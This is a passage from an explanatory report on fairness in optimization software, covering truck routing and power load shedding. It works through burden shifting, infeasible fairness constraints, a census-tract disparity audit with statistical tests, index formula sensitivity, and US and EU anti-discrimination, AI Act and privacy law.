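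The minimax rule reduced outages for Indigenous residents but increased them for everyone else. White residents lost 0.49% of their demand instead of 0.29%, and Hispanic residents lost 0.67% instead of 0.48%. With one index, requiring a minimum reduction in outages lowered the overall loss from 0.49% to 0.41%, though an extra constraint would normally raise it. This was possible because minimax allows avoidable losses outside the worst-off group, and the requirement happened to lead to a better plan.

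### Burdens pushed next door

Protecting some areas still lets the optimizer shift the burden to others. In the truck example with bad data, the rule that Low must be no worse off held Low's traffic to 200 trucks but let Mid's rise to 600. Adding a cap of 400 everywhere changes the plan to 200, 400 and 300 trucks, and the true total rises from $12,200 to $12,400.

Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, show the same effect in a power network with ten customers. They simulated 9,765 combinations of storm damage and gave two customers double weight in the objective. Those two lost less power, but two customers with ordinary weight lost more. Overall, the cuts were about as uneven as before, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.85 instead of 0.86. Combining the weights with a limit on inequality worked better. With a fairly strict limit, the two protected customers' share of all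 lost power fell from 18% to 2.5%.

Legal boundaries create the same incentive. If New Jersey's income test is the only one that matters in two adjoining block groups, and 36% of households are poor in one but 34% in the other, a company can avoid the law by moving its site across the street. Its smoke may still reach the same homes. A limit that tightens gradually as poverty rises would remove the sudden jump at 35%, but it would be harder to explain and enforce.

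New Jersey's rules address one case of this problem, industrial land where nobody lives. A block group without residents cannot meet any of the three tests for an overburdened community, so the rules also cover facilities in empty block groups that touch one. Industry challengers argue that the statute covers only facilities inside overburdened communities. The appeals court disagreed, partly because applicants must assess burdens "located in or affecting" the community. The question is one of four before the state Supreme Court. If the challengers win, the land nearest to many protected homes could fall outside the law.

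### Constraints that no plan can meet

Constraints that work separately can be impossible to satisfy together. The city can cap every neighborhood at 400 trucks, or it can ban trucks from Low. If it does both, Mid and Hill can take only 800 of the city's 900 trucks. The software then returns no plan, and someone has to decide which constraint to relax, possibly during an emergency.

Sundar and colleagues measured how often this happens as a fairness constraint tightens. If d₁ to dₙ are the amounts of power that n customers lose, their constraint is

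(1 − ε + ε√n) × √(d₁² + … + dₙ²) ≤ d₁ + … + dₙ

The number ε (epsilon, unrelated to the privacy setting of the same name) runs from 0, which permits any distribution, to 1, which requires everyone to lose the same amount. All 9,765 cases had a solution at 0.5 or below, but 813 had none at 0.6 and 1,715 had none at 0.9. At 1, only 634 cases could be solved. Raising ε can never reduce the total outage. In the worst case compared, the total was 142% above the minimum at 0.5 and 402% above it at 0.9.

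Some of the extra power cuts made to satisfy the constraint may help no one. Suppose a storm disconnects one of four towns, which loses 10 megawatts whatever the utility does, while the other three have all the power they need. At ε = 0.5, a plan that leaves the three fully supplied breaks the constraint. The plan that meets it with the smallest total cut takes about 1.9 megawatts from each of them, which does nothing for the disconnected town. This is the leveling down that the range rule probably produced in the shutoff test. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) limits a Gini coefficient of power cuts and reports only a marginal rise in the total, but a limit on inequality alone always permits cuts that help no one.

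A cap on the size of the burden is usually safer than a limit on inequality. The cap is more likely to have no solution, but officials can see when that happens. If the utility caps every town's loss at 8 megawatts, the software reports that no plan complies, and officials learn that they need a generator or a faster repair.

If a strict cap could leave the software with no valid plan, planners can replace it with a penalty. In the truck example, the city could add a penalty to the optimizer's total cost for every truck above 400 in a neighborhood. Breaking the cap saves at most $2 a truck, so a $3 penalty keeps every neighborhood within the cap whenever that is possible. If the city also bans trucks from Low, the software sends the 100 extra trucks through Mid, the cheaper of the two remaining neighborhoods, and reports the breach. A $1.50 penalty would look similar in the settings, but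 the optimizer would exceed the cap every day because the $2 saving is larger than the penalty.

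## How can the harm be found when the data name nobody?

A cap or a penalty controls only the burdens that somebody measures. An optimizer usually reports totals, and the phone data behind its plan contain no ages or incomes. But an auditor can map any plan's burdens by area and compare them with the ages and incomes that the census publishes by area, without learning who anyone is.

### An audit of eight tracts

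Suppose routing software proposes new truck routes through eight census tracts with 1,000 residents each. An auditor lists the trucks per hour in each tract under the new plan, alongside census counts of poor residents and residents over 65. The auditor also needs a baseline, here the city's current plan.

| Tract | Poor residents | Residents over 65 | Trucks per hour now | Trucks per hour, new plan | Change |
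|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| B | 350 | 250 | 16 | 26 | +10 |
| C | 300 | 100 | 26 | 20 | −6 |
| D | 200 | 300 | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| E | 150 | 200 | 14 | 8 | −6 |
| F | 100 | 150 | 14 | 8 | −6 |
| G | 60 | 250 | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| H | 40 | 250 | 10 | 4 | −6 |

To find the burden on the average poor resident, the auditor multiplies each tract's hourly truck count by its number of poor residents, adds the results and divides by the city's 1,600 poor residents. Under the new plan, the average poor resident is exposed to 20.9 trucks an hour, compared with 13.5 for everyone else. That gap is 7.4 trucks an hour, but a gap of 3.0 already exists, so the new plan adds 4.4. Without this baseline, the auditor would attribute the whole gap to the software.

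The plan hardly changes the burden by age. The average resident over 65 gets 0.5 more trucks an hour, and the average younger resident gets 0.1 fewer.

The auditor then checks whether chance could produce such a pattern. The new plan adds trucks in three tracts and removes them from five, and there are 56 ways to choose three tracts out of eight. Only two of them raise the burden on poor residents by as much as the plan does, so a random choice would do so 3.6% of the time. For residents over 65, 23 of the 56 do, or 41%. The auditor therefore has some evidence that the plan favors richer tracts and none that it favors younger ones. The test only addresses whether the same software is likely to repeat the pattern, and the truck noise in tract D is the same whatever the result.

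This test treats tracts as interchangeable, but trucks follow roads, so neighboring tracts tend to gain or lose traffic together. As a result, the test makes a chance disparity look rarer than it is. A better test would compare the chosen plan with others the city could have chosen. The auditor could have the software generate several hundred plans that cost at most 1% more than the cheapest one. If most of them send fewer trucks past poor residents than the chosen plan does, the city could have avoided the disparity at little cost.

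Finally, the auditor repeats the calculation at other scales. Suppose the city groups its tracts into four districts, A with H, B with G, C with F and D with E, and averages the trucks within each. Three districts then gain 2 trucks an hour and the fourth loses 6. On these figures, the new plan does not change the average poor resident's burden. The same areal-unit problem arose with hazardous-waste sites. To keep a city from picking whichever units make its plan look acceptable, the auditor should choose the main unit before seeing any results, based on how far the harm travels, and publish results for the other units alongside those for the main one.

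Joining the data is rarely this simple, because infrastructure seldom follows census boundaries. *Beyond Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a wildfire study that had to match census tracts to junctions in a power grid. It matched them by distance, but according to the study, dividing the population among the junctions differently could change the results. Ready-made software can help with the mapping. John (2026) uses one such tool in *Mapping Data Center Development Using Urban's Spatial Equity Data Tool* to show where companies are building data centers in Georgia.

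### What an area's average hides

An audit by tract still risks the ecological fallacy, which is inferring facts about individuals from an area's average. Coston and colleagues point out that 52% of Atlanta's residents are African American, but that does not guarantee that about half of the phones recorded there belong to African Americans.

The truck audit similarly assumes that everyone in a tract bears the same burden. This is reasonable for soot that drifts across a whole tract, or for the closure of its only clinic, but it can be badly wrong when the burden varies from street to street. Suppose all 20 trucks in tract D use one avenue, where 250 people live, and 150 of them are poor tenants in a senior building. Three-quarters of D's poor residents then live on the truck route, compared with one in eight of its other residents. The audit cannot detect this gap, because it records D only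 as a tract with an average poverty rate. The audit can also overstate the burden on poor residents, for example if the trucks in poor tract A pass the homes of its few rich residents.

Separate totals for poverty and age also don't show how many people are both poor and elderly. Tract D has 200 poor residents and 300 over 65, so anywhere from 0 to 200 people could be both. If a tract of N people has P poor residents and E elderly ones, the overlap is at least P + E − N (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of P and E. The lower limit is useful to an auditor only where both groups are large, so it doesn't help in a mixed district. The Census Bureau publishes poverty by age for tracts, but those figures come from a survey that may have reached only a few poor elderly people in each one.

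Testing age and race together is still worthwhile. At North Carolina polling places where voters were both older and less white, the phone data missed far more visits than a check on age alone would have shown.

### Testing places instead of people

An auditor can also test for unequal treatment of places without data on residents. In research on spatial fairness, location is the protected characteristic because it can stand in for race or income. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) reviews earlier methods. One measures how much a model's performance varies across different ways of dividing the map, and another is a statistical test for models that make yes-or-no decisions.

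A scan is one way to run such a test. Suppose a program decides which repair requests a city treats as urgent. The auditor draws hundreds of circles on the map, compares the share of urgent decisions inside and outside each one, and records the largest gap. The auditor then shuffles the decisions among the requests 999 times and records the largest gap each time. If the real gap is larger than all 999, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 1,000. Comparing only the largest gaps guards against the false alarms that come from testing many circles separately. Testing 100 circles separately at the 5% level would flag about five of them on average, even in a fair city.

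A scan finds where treatment differs, but the auditor still needs census data to find out who lives there, since the flagged area may be rich. The scan can also miss a program that treats every poor area slightly worse, because no single area would stand out.

*Models and Mechanisms for Spatial Data Fairness* (2022) defines fairness differently, requiring that nearby places get similar results. For example, two neighboring homes should have similar insurance premiums. It proposes one definition based on distance from a reference point and a broader one based on zones, which may make the data less useful than the first would. Such a rule would soften sharp boundaries like the 35% poverty line in New Jersey's law. But a plan that sent trucks down every street of a poor district would easily satisfy the rule, because each street would be treated like its neighbors.

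Most of these tests tie each person to one fixed place, usually home, although people spend much of their time elsewhere. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* extends the tests to the places each person visits. This probably matters less for retired people who are home most of the day than for commuters, and it requires records of individual movements, which a city with only aggregate data does not have. The field is young, and *Spatial Fairness* (2024), which argues for more work on it, found only a handful of methods and concluded that they fell short.

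### Which tracts count as vulnerable?

Many audits use an index that combines pollution, health and income into one score instead of separate counts of poor or elderly residents. The formula for combining them can change which neighborhoods rank highest. In the version that researchers audited, California's screening tool, CalEnviroScreen, gave each census tract a pollution score and a population score, each up to 10, and multiplied them. Suppose one tract scores 9 for pollution and 3 for population, and another scores 5.5 for both. Multiplying gives 27 and about 30, so the second tract ranks higher. Averaging gives 6 and 5.5, so the first tract ranks higher. Both formulas are defensible, but a tract near the cutoff could gain or lose disadvantaged-community status depending on which one the state uses.

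Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool*, rebuilt CalEnviroScreen from public data and varied the choices in its formula. Their 2023 preprint, *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, reports that 16% of tracts could change designation. They estimate that being designated raised a tract's funding by 104% (range 62 to 145%), which came to $2.08 billion over four years. They also found that someone who controlled the formula could adjust it to favor particular places. The funding figure is an estimate of what designation caused, so it is less certain than the finding that designations change with the formula, which anyone can check by recalculating the scores.

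The federal index used in the Texas power-line study had a different weakness. According to Pollack and colleagues, a tract qualified if it crossed the threshold in one category of burden or lay within the boundaries of a federally recognized tribe. The tribal criterion did not cover Indigenous people who lived outside those boundaries, which helps explain why a 40% share for disadvantaged tracts often left them worse off. The index also measured wildfire risk by how fires spread, while the study examined where power lines start them.

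An auditor can limit these problems by repeating the audit with several indexes and with plain counts of poor and elderly residents. If tract-level disparity appears under all of them, the formula did not create it. The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024) recommends checking each step of a tool's construction both statistically and with the communities the tool describes. Residents of tract D, for example, could tell the auditor about the senior building.

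### Audits that need names

Removing ages and addresses from location data protects the privacy of the people in it, but makes some audits harder because it also hides whether older people are missing. There are two ways to recover some of that information without publishing anything about individuals.

One way to find the harm is to link the anonymous data to government records that contain names and ages, as Coston and colleagues did with voter files. They require that the linking not introduce a factor that affects both the estimated ages and the estimated coverage, and that places not be selected for the sample because of some combination of the two. Few other records meet these conditions as well as a list of who voted where. Records of senior transit passes might work for buses, but they would leave out older people who have stopped riding.

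The second is a trusted third party, such as a statistics office, that holds addresses, ages and incomes. The city sends it the plan, with the number of trucks on each block. The office matches the blocks to its own records and returns only the averages for each group. This would reveal the gap in tract D without the personal records leaving the office. The office would still have to add noise or withhold results for very small groups, and an error of 10 people is 7% of the 150 tenants in the senior building. The arrangement also depends on the office being independent of the city, and on residents trusting it with data they gave for another purpose.

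### What US law still requires

Federal law offers few remedies to a neighborhood that can prove a disparity. In 1994, President Clinton signed Executive Order 12898, directing agencies to address disproportionately high health and environmental effects on minority and low-income populations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, along with President Biden's orders on environmental justice.

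Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. For decades, federal departments also had regulations against disparate impact, meaning policies that harm one racial group more than others, even unintentionally. The Department of Justice (2025) ended its rule on December 10, 2025, and the Department of Transportation (2026) followed on June 11, 2026. The transportation rule had covered how programs were run and where facilities were located. The Department of Commerce (2026) and the Department of Education (2026) made matching changes, as did the Department of Health and Human Services, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

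The Department of Transportation argues that Congress banned only intentional discrimination, and that liability for unintended effects pushes cities to make decisions by race. It relies on *Alexander v. Sandoval*, a 2001 case in which the Supreme Court found "considerable tension" between regulations imposing such liability and its earlier rulings, but assumed without deciding that the regulations were valid. The argument from the statute's wording is strong. But a test of effects suited software much better than a test of intent does, because a city that minimizes travel time has no discriminatory purpose, however lopsided the result.

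The practical loss is smaller than it appears. *Sandoval* had already barred private lawsuits under these regulations, so residents depended on the departments to enforce them. Title VI also never covered income or age. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 applies to federally funded programs, but it permits decisions based on reasonable factors other than age, which would probably include travel time.

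Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and under the Supreme Court's 1977 *Arlington Heights* decision, a court can treat an unequal effect as a starting point for inferring intent. Some states go further, as New Jersey does in issuing permits for polluting facilities. Elsewhere, an audit is mostly useful for persuading a city council.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These duties apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed them partly because technical standards were late.

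The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also clarified what counts as a safety component. Software used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimizing performance does not count, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published before that amendment, give examples:

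| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes |
| Analyzes traffic flow but does not directly change how traffic is managed | No |
| Monitors pressure in the drinking-water supply | Yes |
| Predicts sewer overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines that have separate safety systems | No |

The guidelines, which are a non-binding draft, add that a system counts as high-risk only if a member state has designated its operator as a critical entity. Under the guidelines, a European version of Project Green Light would probably fall outside the high-risk rules because engineers accept or reject each suggestion, even though those suggestions can affect how long an older person waits to cross the street.

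The Act also defines danger mainly by what happens when a system fails, but a signal program can work as designed and still keep one neighborhood waiting. Developers of high-risk systems trained on data must look for biases likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and a training set that leaves out slow walkers could plausibly qualify. But the Act exempts critical infrastructure, including traffic and utilities, from two rules that would help neighborhoods more. For most other high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them, and people affected by decisions based on them can demand an explanation.

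The 2026 amendment makes voluntary audits easier but explicitly creates no obligation to run them. It lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". That describes the feedback loop that arises when planners rely on past demand. Auditors must first show that other data, including anonymized data, would not be enough, and they may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else. A city therefore could not simply hand such data to an outside auditor under this provision, so it looks safer to send the plan to an office that already has the records. Age and income are not on the list of sensitive categories, so checks for harm to poor or elderly residents need only meet the ordinary rules for personal data.

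Older EU anti-discrimination law may reach further than the AI Act. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), a power company had mounted electricity meters six to seven meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, and at readable height elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that treating a whole district this way could amount to discrimination by ethnic origin, and that a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could bring the claim. The directive the court applied covers race and ethnic origin but not poverty or age.

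### Are anonymous area counts personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover anonymous information, which Recital 26 describes as information that cannot be linked to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. A tally of 400 phones in a tract at noon easily counts as anonymous, but a tally of one phone on a rural block at 3 a.m. may not, because a neighbor could work out whose it is. The phone records behind the counts are personal data, so a company still needs a legal basis to collect them and add them up. California's Consumer Privacy Act similarly exempts aggregate consumer information.

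Stricter privacy rules would do little for the tenants in tract D. Data-protection law gives people rights over information about themselves, such as the right to see it or have it deleted. The tenants are complaining about 20 trucks an hour, and the routing software may never have held a record of any tenant.
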